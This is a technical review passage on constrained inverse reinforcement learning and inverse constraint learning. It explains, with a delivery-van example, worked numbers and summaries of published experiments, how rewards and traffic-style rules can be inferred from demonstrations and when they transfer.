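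| Candidate gap | Best share on fast street, no cap | Driver's shortfall, no cap | Best share, cap of 0.75 | Driver's shortfall, cap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.50 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 (true) | 0.88 | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.236 | 0.75 | 0 |

The observer who ignores the cap rejects the true reward, because a driver free to choose under a gap of 2 would have used the fast street more often than this driver did. Once the observer rules out unlawful alternatives, the driver no longer seems to use the fast street too little.

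A binding rule can therefore widen the set of compatible rewards and still remove a bias. An observer who ignores the rule has only one explanation for the trips the driver didn't make on the fast street, which is that the street isn't worth more. The observer then infers a single, wrong value for the reward gap. An observer who accounts for the rule has a second explanation, that the rule prevented some of those trips, but can't tell from the log how much each contributes. This observer can infer only a range for the gap, but the range contains the true value.

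A stricter rule widens the range. If the permit covered half of all trips, the observer could conclude only that the gap is at least 0. If it covered one trip in a hundred, the lower bound would fall to −4.60, which is almost uninformative about a street worth 2. An observer unaware of this permit would infer a gap of exactly −4.60 and conclude that the driver strongly dislikes the street. As the cap approaches zero, the lower bound disappears, so under a total ban the observer can't infer anything about the forbidden route's reward.

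A planner needs a single reward, but a search may return the wrong end of the range. Suppose the search starts with a gap of 0 and takes small enough steps. The gap grows as long as the policy uses the fast street less than the driver does, and it stops growing at 1.10, when the shares match. The policy never exceeds the cap on the way, so the fine stays at zero and the search returns the same gap as an observer who didn't know about the cap.

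### The extra rewards in general

Theorem 4.5 of the paper describes the whole set of compatible rewards. For a noisily rational driver, with the weight on entropy set to 1 as above, a reward fits if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a),

where v is any function on the states, cᵢ is the cost that rule i limits, and each λᵢ is a number that is zero or positive. If the driver stays strictly below the limit of a rule, its λᵢ must be zero. A rule whose limit the driver reaches exactly is called active.

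The terms before the last sum are the formula of Cao and colleagues, in which potential shaping leaves one free number per state. The last sum is new. It adds the costs of the active rules, each multiplied by any non-negative number, and the set of all such sums is called a cone. An inactive rule adds nothing. If the permit had covered 90% of trips, the driver would have chosen to stop at 88%, the rule would have been inactive, and the observer would have recovered the gap of 2 exactly.

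The four delivery routes show what a cone leaves undetermined. Suppose the observer has the log of the driver whose soft constraint allowed one trip in ten on closed routes. With the main road's reward set to 0, the compatible rewards are −0.89 + λ for the bus lane, 1 for the side street and −5.89 + λ for the footpath, for any λ ≥ 0. The true rewards have λ = 2.89. The observer learns exactly how the open routes compare with each other, and that the bus lane is worth 5 more than the footpath, but learns only a lower bound on the value of the closed routes relative to the open ones.

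The theorem requires some behaviour that satisfies every rule with room to spare while giving each action some probability. A total ban on an action makes this impossible, because the action must have zero probability. The simplest solution is to delete the banned actions from the model. The theorem then applies to the remaining actions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cover demonstrators who aren't noisily rational. In one of their examples, the driver has rewards 0 and 2 and no cap, but a different bonus for variety replaces entropy. This driver always takes the better action. The observer can then conclude only that the gap between the rewards is at least 1, because lowering the reward of an action the driver never takes wouldn't change the driver's behavior. So even without rules, the result of one free number per state depends on the driver taking every action at least occasionally.

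### Folding the rule into the reward

A fine can replace the cap, as it did the soft constraint on the closed routes, so an observer who ignores the cap in effect recovers the reward minus the fine. In the two-route example, the fine is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a fine reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly whenever the bonus added to the reward is strictly concave, as entropy is.

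The right penalty depends on the limit, but a penalty built into the reward stays the same when the limit changes.

| New cap on the fast street | Fine with the same effect | Driver's share of trips | Van's share with the old fine folded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 50% | 75% |
| 75% (original) | 0.90 | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.61 | 80% | 75% |
| None | 0 | 88% | 75% |

With the original cap, no test of behaviour could distinguish the folded reward from the true one. With a cap of 50%, the van breaks the law on a quarter of its trips. A designer can prevent that by also giving the planner the new cap, but this doesn't help in the last two rows, where the folded reward still deducts a fine that no longer applies.

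The rewards that constrained IRL finds are reliable when the rule gets stricter. If the cap falls to 50%, every gap of 1.10 or more takes the van to 50%, which is what the driver would do. This holds in general for a single rule in an unchanged environment, because two compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping and the size of the fine, and a lower limit can only raise the fine needed. When the rule is relaxed, compatible rewards can lead to different behavior. Without a cap, a gap of 1.10 takes the van to 75% and a gap of 3 takes it to 95%, although both fitted the original log perfectly.

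This asymmetry is fairly acceptable for a law-abiding van, because mistakes made after a rule is relaxed leave the customer worse off but break no law. It is less acceptable when several rules apply, because tightening one may lower the fine needed for another, and the compatible rewards can then conflict again.

### What full transfer requires

A designer may want more than this, such as a reward learned in one town that also works in the next, under whatever rules that town has. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises to a set of new settings if all the rewards it could return lead to the same best behaviour in each setting. Their Theorem 4.12 covers all settings that combine transition probabilities close to the original ones with any possible limit for each rule. For a noisily rational driver, IRL generalises to all of these settings if and only if every compatible reward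 equals the true reward plus a constant. This holds however narrowly "close" is defined.

One half of the proof is immediate, since a constant never affects behaviour. The other half starts by raising the limits until no rule is active. The fines then drop out, and two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can differ only by potential shaping. But potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities, and any neighbourhood contains two environments whose shaping adjustments have only constants in common. A reward that is right in both can therefore differ from the true reward only by a constant.

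If there is more than one state and the observer puts no restriction on the reward, the log never meets this standard, even if the observer has read the law, because potential shaping alone adds one free number per state. But the standard is demanding. It requires identical behaviour in every nearby setting, and a designer might accept a small loss.

### Restricting the reward with features

To recover the true reward, the observer can restrict the candidates to weighted sums of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did. According to the paper, if the true reward is among these candidates, it is the only one that fits, as long as no weighted sum of the features, except zero, equals a potential-shaping adjustment plus a weighted sum of the rules' costs.

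A computer can check the condition with matrices. Let Φ have one column for each feature, and let Ξ have one column for each state's shaping adjustment and one for each rule's cost. The condition is

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

where the rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. In words, putting the two matrices side by side must not create any new overlap.

The four routes pass the test if the only feature is time saved, at 2, 1, 0 and −3. With only one decision, potential shaping can only add the same number to every route, and the rule's cost is 1 for the bus lane and the footpath. Any combination of the two gives the side street and the main road the same value, but time saved differs between them. The observer can therefore find the weight on time saved from the open routes alone. The driver took the side street on 66% of trips and the main road on 24%,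 so their values differ by ln(0.66/0.24), or about 1. Their time saved also differs by 1, so the weight is 1. It follows that the bus lane is worth 2 and the footpath −3, and that the fine was 2.89.

A feature that marks whether a route is closed to vans would fail because it is identical to the rule's cost. The two-route example fails whatever the features are. Combinations of a constant and the cost of the fast street can produce every possible pair of rewards, so no feature can be independent of them.

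To use the condition, the designer must assume that nothing in the driver's reward coincides with what the law forbids. The log may not be enough to confirm this. Suppose the driver dislikes the noise of buses, so that the bus lane is worth 1 rather than 2. If the lane is completely closed, every trip is consistent with a model based on time alone, and the observer will confidently infer 2. The rank condition guarantees a unique answer only within the chosen class of rewards, and the designer remains responsible for choosing that class. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing both the transition probabilities and the rules.

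### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in 2023 on a simulated grid of 36 cells. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and it reaches the intended cell 90% of the time and lands in a random neighbouring cell otherwise. Two cells give a reward of 0.5 and the rest give none. Two rectangles of cells are restricted, and the agent may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each.

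They compared constrained IRL with IRL that ignores the rectangles, and gave each method two sets of features. The restricted set had one feature for each of the grid's 20 boundary cells and satisfied the rank condition. The full set had one feature for each of the 36 cells and did not satisfy it. Even the full set could represent only rewards that depend on the cell, not on the action. Every method received the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error.

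A planner then maximised each learned reward, first under the original limits and then without them. The loss in the table is how much less true reward the planner's behaviour earns than the best behaviour would.

| Method | Reward features | Loss, original limits | Loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 boundary cells | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained IRL | All 36 cells | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
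| IRL ignoring the rules | 20 boundary cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| IRL ignoring the rules | All 36 cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The average reward is at most 0.5 and the entropy bonus is at most ln 4, about 1.39. A loss of 0.59 is therefore large, and some of it must come from the entropy bonus rather than from missed rewards. Once the limits were gone, the agent in the last row spent about 14% of its discounted time on the wrong state-action pairs, compared with about 1% for constrained IRL with the same 36 features.

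The two rows for IRL without rules show this folding. A reward that can take any value in any cell can include a penalty in exactly the restricted cells, so it fitted the original behaviour ten times better than the boundary features did. It then did twice as badly once the limits were gone, probably for the same reason. In theory the full set could have matched the original behaviour perfectly, so the remaining loss of 0.010 presumably comes from an imperfect search.

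Constrained IRL with all 36 features did better than the theory guarantees. Many rewards would have passed the test under the original limits, and some of them would have failed badly later, but the search happened to return one close to the true reward. In the two-route example, a similar search can end at the biased edge of the range, so the 0.0017 is encouraging for this grid but doesn't guarantee a similar result on another.

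The near-perfect result in the first row is best read as a check of the mathematics. The simulation used one map, one true reward and one pair of rules, the simulated demonstrator satisfied every assumption, and the boundary features could express the true reward. Researchers studying a human driver would have to guess at conditions that a simulation lets them set.

### How much the ideal case assumes

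The observer must have the right rules. If the permit covers 75% of trips but the observer believes it covers 90%, the rule looks inactive, and the observer infers a gap of exactly 1.10, as if there were no rule. If the observer instead believes the permit covers fewer trips than it does, the driver can appear to break the law, and then no reward is compatible with the driver's behavior. The same happens when the driver does break the law.

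Written rules have an advantage over rules inferred from behaviour because they do not depend on how a particular vehicle moves. A road sign, for example, is the same for a lorry and a bicycle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a constraint learned from demonstrations approximates the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. That set depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle moves, so the learned constraint may not apply to a vehicle that moves differently.

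Constrained IRL also assumes that the driver goes right up to the limit whenever that is advantageous, but many people leave a margin. Suppose a cautious driver with the 75% permit stops at 60% to be sure of never exceeding it. Constrained IRL corrects for the rule only when the driver's share equals the cap, so it treats the 60% as a free choice and infers a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is further from the truth than the 1.10 inferred by the observer who ignored the permit for the driver at the limit. The problem matters for legal rules in particular, because people often respect the law by keeping well clear of its limits.

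The remaining idealisation is that the occupancy measure is known exactly. The paper bounds the number of demonstrations needed for behaviour nearly as good as the driver's under the original rules, but its transfer theorems assume unlimited data and a perfectly optimal driver.

### Transfer with imperfect knowledge

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied how much goes wrong in IRL without constraints when a reward only nearly fits the demonstrators. They started from the result that two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and found that a yes-or-no test of "sufficiently different" is too weak.

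Their counterexample has two states, one worth 1 and the other 0. In the first environment, the next state doesn't depend on the action, so the demonstrator acts at random whatever the reward is. In the second, one action has a very slight effect. The two environments pass the test for being different enough, but the exact opposite of the true reward still explains the first demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a planner using the opposite reward steers towards the state worth 0.

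Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the test with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments allow potential shaping. If both demonstrators are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (κ sin²(θ/2)),

where κ is a constant of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. In their simulations on a windy grid, stronger winds from different directions increased the angle and improved transfer. They also proved that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers to similar environments with a limited loss, which softens the all-or-nothing verdict of Theorem 4.12. The bounds are loose. For entropy, the constant grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the theorems describe the worst case.

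These results don't cover rules, but the rank condition on features is also a yes-or-no test, so the same doubt applies. Suppose the bus lane is completely closed and the side street saves 0.1 instead of 1. The observer can still find the weight on time saved from the open routes. But the time saved by the bus lane is now 20 times the difference between those routes, so any error in comparing them is multiplied by 20 in the lane's inferred value.

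More recent work tries to gather better data. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner cycles through the available environments until its reward estimate is good enough to guide its choices, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to be most informative about the poorly estimated parts of the reward. The worst loss across the available environments is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's noise level is known. Transfer remains difficult outside such settings. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026)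 call it unreliable for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals, and propose a neural-network method that they tested on simulated control tasks.

Just as an observer can learn more about a reward by choosing environments, it can learn more by watching the same driver under different limits. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed learning from several demonstrators with different dynamics and constraints as future work. In the two-route example, one change of permit is enough. If the driver's permit later covers 95% of trips, the driver takes the fast street on 88% of trips. This is below the new limit, so the rule is no longer active, and the observer can replace the lower bound of 1.10 with a value of 2.

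## Learning unknown rules from what demonstrators avoid

An observer who doesn't know the rules cannot use constrained IRL and must instead use inverse constraint learning, which takes the reward as known and infers the rules.

If demonstrators never take an action that would earn them a high reward, something probably forbids it, whereas avoiding a low-reward action needs no such explanation. Scobee and Sastry gave a way to compute this inference in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and most later methods build on it.

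### How much a ban explains

The observer starts with a model of the town that includes the reward but none of the unknown rules, and with a log of N trips that all obey those rules. A candidate ban C removes every trajectory that touches a forbidden state or action. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the probability of the log is then

P(log | C) = exp(r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over the trajectories that C leaves available. If C forbids even one trip in the log, the probability is zero.

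A ban that rules out none of the logged trips leaves the numerator unchanged and makes Z smaller. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of p, Z is multiplied by 1 − p, and the N logged trips together become 1/(1 − p)ᴺ times as likely. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate bans as equally probable before seeing the trips, so the ban that makes the trips most likely is also the most probable given them.

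The driver has rewards 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the log contains ten trips, seven by the side street and three by the main road. Only the bus lane and the footpath can be closed, because the log contains trips on the other two routes.

| Bans already inferred | Candidate ban | Share of expected trips it removes | Likelihood of the ten trips multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bus lane | 66% | 52,000 |
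| None | Footpath | 0.4% | 1.05 |
| Bus lane | Footpath | 1.3% | 1.14 |

After three lawful trips, the evidence favours a closed bus lane over an open one by 26 to 1. The footpath is also closed, but reaching the same ratio for it would take about 245 trips, because a driver who finds it slow and awkward would hardly ever use it even if it were open. Behaviour therefore gives very little evidence of rules against unattractive acts, however strict those rules are.

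This is harmless as long as the van has the same reward as the driver, because its best route then avoids the footpath too. It becomes a problem when the reward changes. Suppose the van also delivers to a house halfway along the footpath, and using the footpath on those trips earns a reward of 2. If the observer has inferred only the bus-lane ban, the van has no rule against using the footpath.

### The algorithm

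If the observer could choose any set of bans, the most likely set would always forbid everything that the log does not contain. One remedy is to consider only a short list of plausible rules. Another is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set, which is how Liu and colleagues restate the objective. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so a direct search quickly becomes impractical. Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time:

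1. List the candidates. Each is a ban on a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as "any road with a bus symbol".
2. Work out how a noisily rational agent would behave under the bans inferred so far, and what share of its trajectories would touch each candidate at least once.
3. Cross out every candidate that a demonstration touches.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest share.
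5. Check how much closer this ban brings the predicted behaviour to the observed behaviour. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop without adding it.
6. Otherwise add the ban and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs a small change to the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues, which counts how often an agent visits a place. Banning a street removes a trajectory only once, even if it crosses that street five times, so the new version counts trajectories instead of visits.

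The check in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. Adding a ban that removes a share p of the expected trajectories lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p). The reduction is 1.09 for the bus lane and 0.013 for the footpath. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the algorithm adds the bus lane ban and then stops.

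Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the likelihood of a log falls with every extra trip. But with a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm can only find bans on things that at least 9.5% of the expected trajectories would touch, no matter how much data it has. After a thousand lawful trips, adding a ban on the footpath would make the log about 600,000 times as likely, but the algorithm still wouldn't add it. Lowering the threshold would reveal the ban, but in their tests lower thresholds also produced more false ones.

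Choosing one ban at a time can miss a better combination. The shortfall is limited, because after i rounds the chosen bans remove at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i bans would remove. This is 75% for two bans and never drops below 63%. The guarantee is about how much avoidance the bans explain. It does not mean that 63% of them are real rules.

In a 2019 simulation, agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely make that move anyway.

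Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had already used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. They used that reward and the volunteers' walks to infer which cells were blocked. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free cells.

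This two-stage design suits legal rules fairly well. When a city closes a lane, for example, the log from before the closure shows what drivers want, and the log from after it shows what they now avoid. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else that affects driving, such as roadworks or a new camera, changed on the same day.

The requirement that every demonstration obey the rule is harder to satisfy. If just one trip in a log of ten thousand uses the bus lane, step 3 removes the ban from the list. Scobee and Sastry identify this weakness, and methods that infer soft constraints from imperfect demonstrators try to fix it.

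### Continuous and unpredictable environments

A list of candidate bans works on a grid but not on a road, where position and speed vary continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) keeps the list and divides a continuous system into cells. In the paper's tests on a simulated pendulum, the inferred constraints carried over well to the original continuous system.

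Malik and colleagues dropped the list in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and trained a neural network ζ(s, a) to output a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean that an action is allowed. The value for a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the values along it. To make the demonstrations more likely, the training follows the gradient

(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the current policy's trajectories).

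The first term raises ζ where demonstrators go, and the second lowers it where the policy goes. Where the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the two terms cancel and ζ doesn't change. The policy then learns again under the updated constraint, and the cycle repeats. An extra penalty keeps ζ close to 1 unless the data support a ban, which serves the same purpose as the stopping threshold.

They tested the method in 2021 on two simulated robots that can run more easily backwards than forwards. The hidden rule forbade moving more than 3 units backwards. The method learned to follow this rule, as did a competing method adapted from imitation learning, which was also given the known reward. The two methods performed equally well on the original task.

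The two methods differed when Malik and colleagues gave the learned constraints to two other robots: the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled, and a simple point that earns reward by moving in a circle. With the new method's constraint, both robots reached the demonstrators' level. With the rival's constraint, neither broke the rule, but both earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because it forbade far too much. Good behaviour on the original task is therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint is correct.

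Both methods assume an environment without randomness. The maximum-entropy formula scores whole trajectories, including the parts decided by luck, so it overestimates how attractive a gamble is. Suppose a driver can take the main road, worth 0, or a shortcut over a level crossing, worth 4 if the barrier is up and −1 if it is down. The barrier is up one time in ten, so the shortcut is worth −0.5 on average. The trajectory formula, even when weighted by the chance of each outcome, predicts the shortcut on 85% of trips, because the exponential of the rare good outcome's reward is so large. A model in which the driver chooses before seeing the barrier predicts 38%.

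If the driver never takes the shortcut in ten trips, the log is about 200 million times as likely with a ban as without one under the first model, but only about 115 times as likely under the second. The observer mistakes the driver's ordinary caution for obedience to a ban.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) uses causal entropy to avoid this mistake. The running time of an earlier causal-entropy method by McPherson and colleagues (2021) grows with the cube of the number of states, which rules out continuous environments. The newer method trains a policy to maximise the known reward minus a weighted sum of features. A feature's weight, which never drops below zero, rises when the policy accumulates more of that feature than the demonstrators do. A neural network can also learn the features.

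In their grid world, the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of the action it chose. As this became more frequent, the new method earned only slightly less reward and broke the rules only slightly more often, while methods based on ordinary entropy failed.

Baert and colleagues also tested their method on a highway task built from recorded traffic in Germany, with a minimum distance to other cars in one version and a maximum speed in the other. Their method clearly outperformed the others, but no method always obeyed the rule. Even an agent trained on the true rule didn't, because some recorded cars were already breaking it when the agent took over. The benchmark's designers had picked the limits arbitrarily, and the demonstrations came from an agent trained to respect them. The result therefore shows that the method can recover a limit in realistic traffic, but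 not that it can find the rules German drivers follow.

### Several tasks under one rule

The earlier trips revealed little about the footpath ban because the driver had no reason to break it. Deliveries to the house along the footpath give the driver a reason, because that route is worth 2. Ten of these trips that avoid the footpath multiply the likelihood of a ban by about 57,000, compared with 1.14 before. This assumes that the observer has already inferred the bus-lane ban and that the other rewards stay the same. An observer who wants to learn a rule should therefore look for people who would gain by breaking it.

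Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built this into a method in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-Task Demonstrations*. In the description by Qadri and colleagues, whose work on reachable tubes uses the same method, it is a game between two players. For each task, the policy player finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then picks the cost function c that maximises

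(1/K) Σₖ [ cost of the learner's policies on task k − cost of the demonstrator's policy on task k ],

where K is the number of tasks and the learner's cost is an average over all rounds so far. A good constraint is expensive for the learner and cheap for the demonstrators on every task at once. If an observer watches only trips between the depot and one shop, most of the town is unvisited, and a constraint that closes all of it fits the log. Trips to two hundred addresses leave far fewer streets to close by mistake.

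Demonstrators can also differ in what they want. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, propose MOCI, a method for logs that mix several kinds of people without labels. The observer specifies the number of kinds. MOCI then repeatedly estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each kind, updates each kind's reward weights by maximum-entropy IRL, and adds bans, shared by all kinds, that make the whole log more likely by ruling out unvisited cells.

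The test used small grids with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. One simulated person liked grass and the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. The method received 20 shuffled trajectories, ten from each person. On a grid of 25 cells, its mean squared error in recovering the forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method of Malik and colleagues. If every cell counts as either forbidden or allowed, 0.25 corresponds to about six wrong cells and 0.027 to less than one.

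Separating the two kinds of people seems to contribute little to the improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran the method with only one kind, the error over 50 repetitions was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two. The F1 score, which combines the share of inferred bans that are real with the share of real bans the method finds, was 0.891 for one kind and 0.907 for two. The advantage over the older methods more likely comes from learning the reward instead of taking it as given, although the experiment did not isolate this effect.

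Learning the reward and the rules together also brings back the ambiguity between dislike and prohibition. MOCI inferred that the water was forbidden and also gave it a negative reward for both kinds of people, although either alone would explain why they avoided it. It also incorrectly marked several ordinary cells as forbidden because neither kind of person had any reason to visit them, which is the usual mistake when the demonstrations cover too little of the map.

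### Learning a rule without breaking it

Many of these methods have a practical flaw when the constraints are legal rules. To learn what is forbidden, they train a policy to maximize the reward and check where it goes that the demonstrators do not. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real street the van would have to drive down the bus lane to learn that it is closed. ICSDICE, an offline method by Quan and colleagues (2024), avoids new exploration but needs a second set of recordings that may include violations.

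Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace the forbidden trips with simulated ones. Their method first learns from lawful demonstrations how the vehicle responds to its controls. It then randomly alters the controls in short stretches of a demonstration and uses the learned model to predict where the vehicle would have gone and how much reward it would have earned. If an altered stretch would have earned more than the demonstrated one, including estimated later reward, the method treats it as probably forbidden.

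A short proof supports this step. Suppose the demonstrator's trajectory is the best lawful one, but an altered stretch followed by the best lawful continuation would earn more reward. If the altered stretch were lawful, the whole new trajectory would be lawful and better than the demonstrator's, which contradicts the assumption. The altered stretch must therefore break the rule somewhere.

This is the strictest form of the inference from temptation, and it requires a perfect demonstrator, vehicle model and estimate of the continuation. A noisily rational driver who sometimes takes the main road for no good reason would make the side street look forbidden. In five simulated robot tasks where the true rule was known, Zhang and colleagues found that at least 92% of the selected stretches contained a violation.

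The method also learns from the demonstrated path itself. If a small change to the path would raise the reward, a constraint must be stopping the demonstrator from making it. The network learns to place the edge of the forbidden region where this happens.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden region averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also had the unsafe recordings. For the robots, the table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which the trained robot broke the hidden rule.

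| Simulated robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Method without unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Maximum forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Limit on the movement of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged | Limit on the angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | No further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged | Maximum forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 35% to 97%, though results varied widely between repetitions, and on three of the five tasks the safer robot also received less reward. A robot that exceeds a speed limit on 74 steps in 1,000 has learned something closer to a strong preference than a hard constraint. "Without unsafe data" describes only how the method learns the constraint. To train the robots afterwards, Zhang and colleagues used a further 200,000 recorded steps that may include violations, after filtering out those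 that the learned constraint forbids.

The method also relies on the exact shape of the reward. Replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it raised the half-cheetah's violations from 54.3 to 133.5 steps. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well lowered violations to 51.1 steps, but an observer can do this only if they already know the true reward.

An observer who knows a rule except for one number needs far less data to learn it. Zhang and colleagues gave their program a single demonstration and the form of the rule, "no further back than some limit". For the half-cheetah, it inferred a limit of −2.98, close to the true limit of −3. For a four-legged robot, it inferred −2.05, which is too strict. ICSDICE, given the same form and more data, inferred −1.23 and −3.99, and the second limit would permit violations. Legal rules often have a known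 form but a missing number, such as a speed limit when the camera missed the sign.

### Has the observer learned a rule?

According to Qadri and colleagues, *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that learning a constraint from a single task simplifies to ordinary IRL for certain classes of constraint functions. This is a reason to doubt that the output of all these methods should be called a constraint.

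The reduction takes a few lines of algebra. Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward r, and πᴱ for the demonstrator's policy. The observer looks for a cost c such that no policy with a cost as low as the demonstrator's earns more reward. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to enforce the limit, the quantity to examine is

[V(πᴱ, r) − V(π, r)] + λ[V(π, c) − V(πᴱ, c)].

Values add up, so this equals

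V(πᴱ, r − λc) − V(π, r − λc).

The multiplier and the cost now appear only as the product λc. If the class of allowed cost functions includes every positive multiple of its members, the observer can drop λ and search for a single function. This function must correct the known reward so that the demonstrator does at least as well as anyone else. The problem is then IRL with part of the reward already known. It also covers a total ban, which is the limit as the penalty grows.

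This makes the engineering easier, because IRL programs are simpler than programs that handle a policy, a cost and a multiplier together. It is also a reason for caution in claiming that a machine has learned a rule. A ban on the bus lane explains the ten lawful trips, but a private value of −20 for the lane predicts the same shares to within about one trip in two billion. The observer has learned how the behaviour differs from what the assumed reward predicts, and can call that difference a rule only by assuming that the reward was already complete.

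The lap-track test by Malik and colleagues shows how loosely the term "constraint" can be used. An agent was supposed to drive round a track and received a reward of 3 each time it entered a marked tile, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. From demonstrations of agents driving round properly, the method learned a constraint that prevented this. The constraint was useful, but it fixed a badly designed reward. The same method would learn a driver's private dislike of buses as a traffic law if the observer had left that dislike out of the reward.

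Baert and colleagues disagree, arguing that IRL is unsuitable for learning constraints because it cannot distinguish forbidden places from unrewarding ones when demonstrators visit neither. In their grid world, a competing method based on imitation learning earned the most reward and broke the most rules. But their own method can make the distinction only because it is given the reward in advance. It subtracts weighted features from that reward and adjusts the weights until the learner's feature averages match the demonstrators'. This is maximum-causal-entropy IRL with the known reward held fixed and negative penalties ruled out. The experiment therefore shows that one competing algorithm failed, but not that constraint learning uses information unavailable to IRL.

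Evidence for a rule is stronger when it comes from several tasks or several kinds of demonstrator, because the same correction must then fit people with different aims and cannot reflect just one person's taste. When couriers, commuters and tourists all avoid a street that would save each of them time, a shared prohibition is a natural explanation. But they might also avoid the street because it is full of potholes, so the observer needs evidence from outside the log, such as a sign, to conclude that the law is the cause.

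### Forbidden states and points of no return

Even when the reward is right, the demonstrators obey a real rule, and the observer has unlimited data, the observer usually learns a constraint that excludes more than the rule forbids. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

Suppose there is a barrier line across the entrance to the closed lane, and the law forbids being past it. A van travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. A loaded lorry travelling at the same speed that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres. If the lorry is 20 metres from the line and cannot turn off, it has not yet broken the rule, but it will cross the line whatever its driver does.

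The failure set is the set of states that the rule forbids, here everything past the line. The backward reachable tube contains these states and every state from which entering them is inevitable. With disturbances such as wind, "inevitable" means that no steering can guarantee avoiding the failure set under the worst disturbance. The tube depends on the vehicle, because the van may easily stay behind the line from a state where the lorry cannot.

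The first step of the proof compares a driver who must stay out of the failure set with one who must stay out of the tube. Staying out of the tube also keeps a driver out of the failure set, because the tube contains it. A driver who never enters the failure set also never enters the tube, because entering the tube leads to the failure set with certainty. The two drivers can therefore choose from the same policies, and if they have the same reward, the same policies are best for both. So no one can tell from logs of lawful driving whether the rule forbids crossing the line or approaching it too fast to stop.

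The second step shows which of the two an ideal learner returns. Qadri and colleagues consider one round of learning, beginning with no constraint:

- The learner's policy is noisily rational and unconstrained, so it visits every state with some probability.
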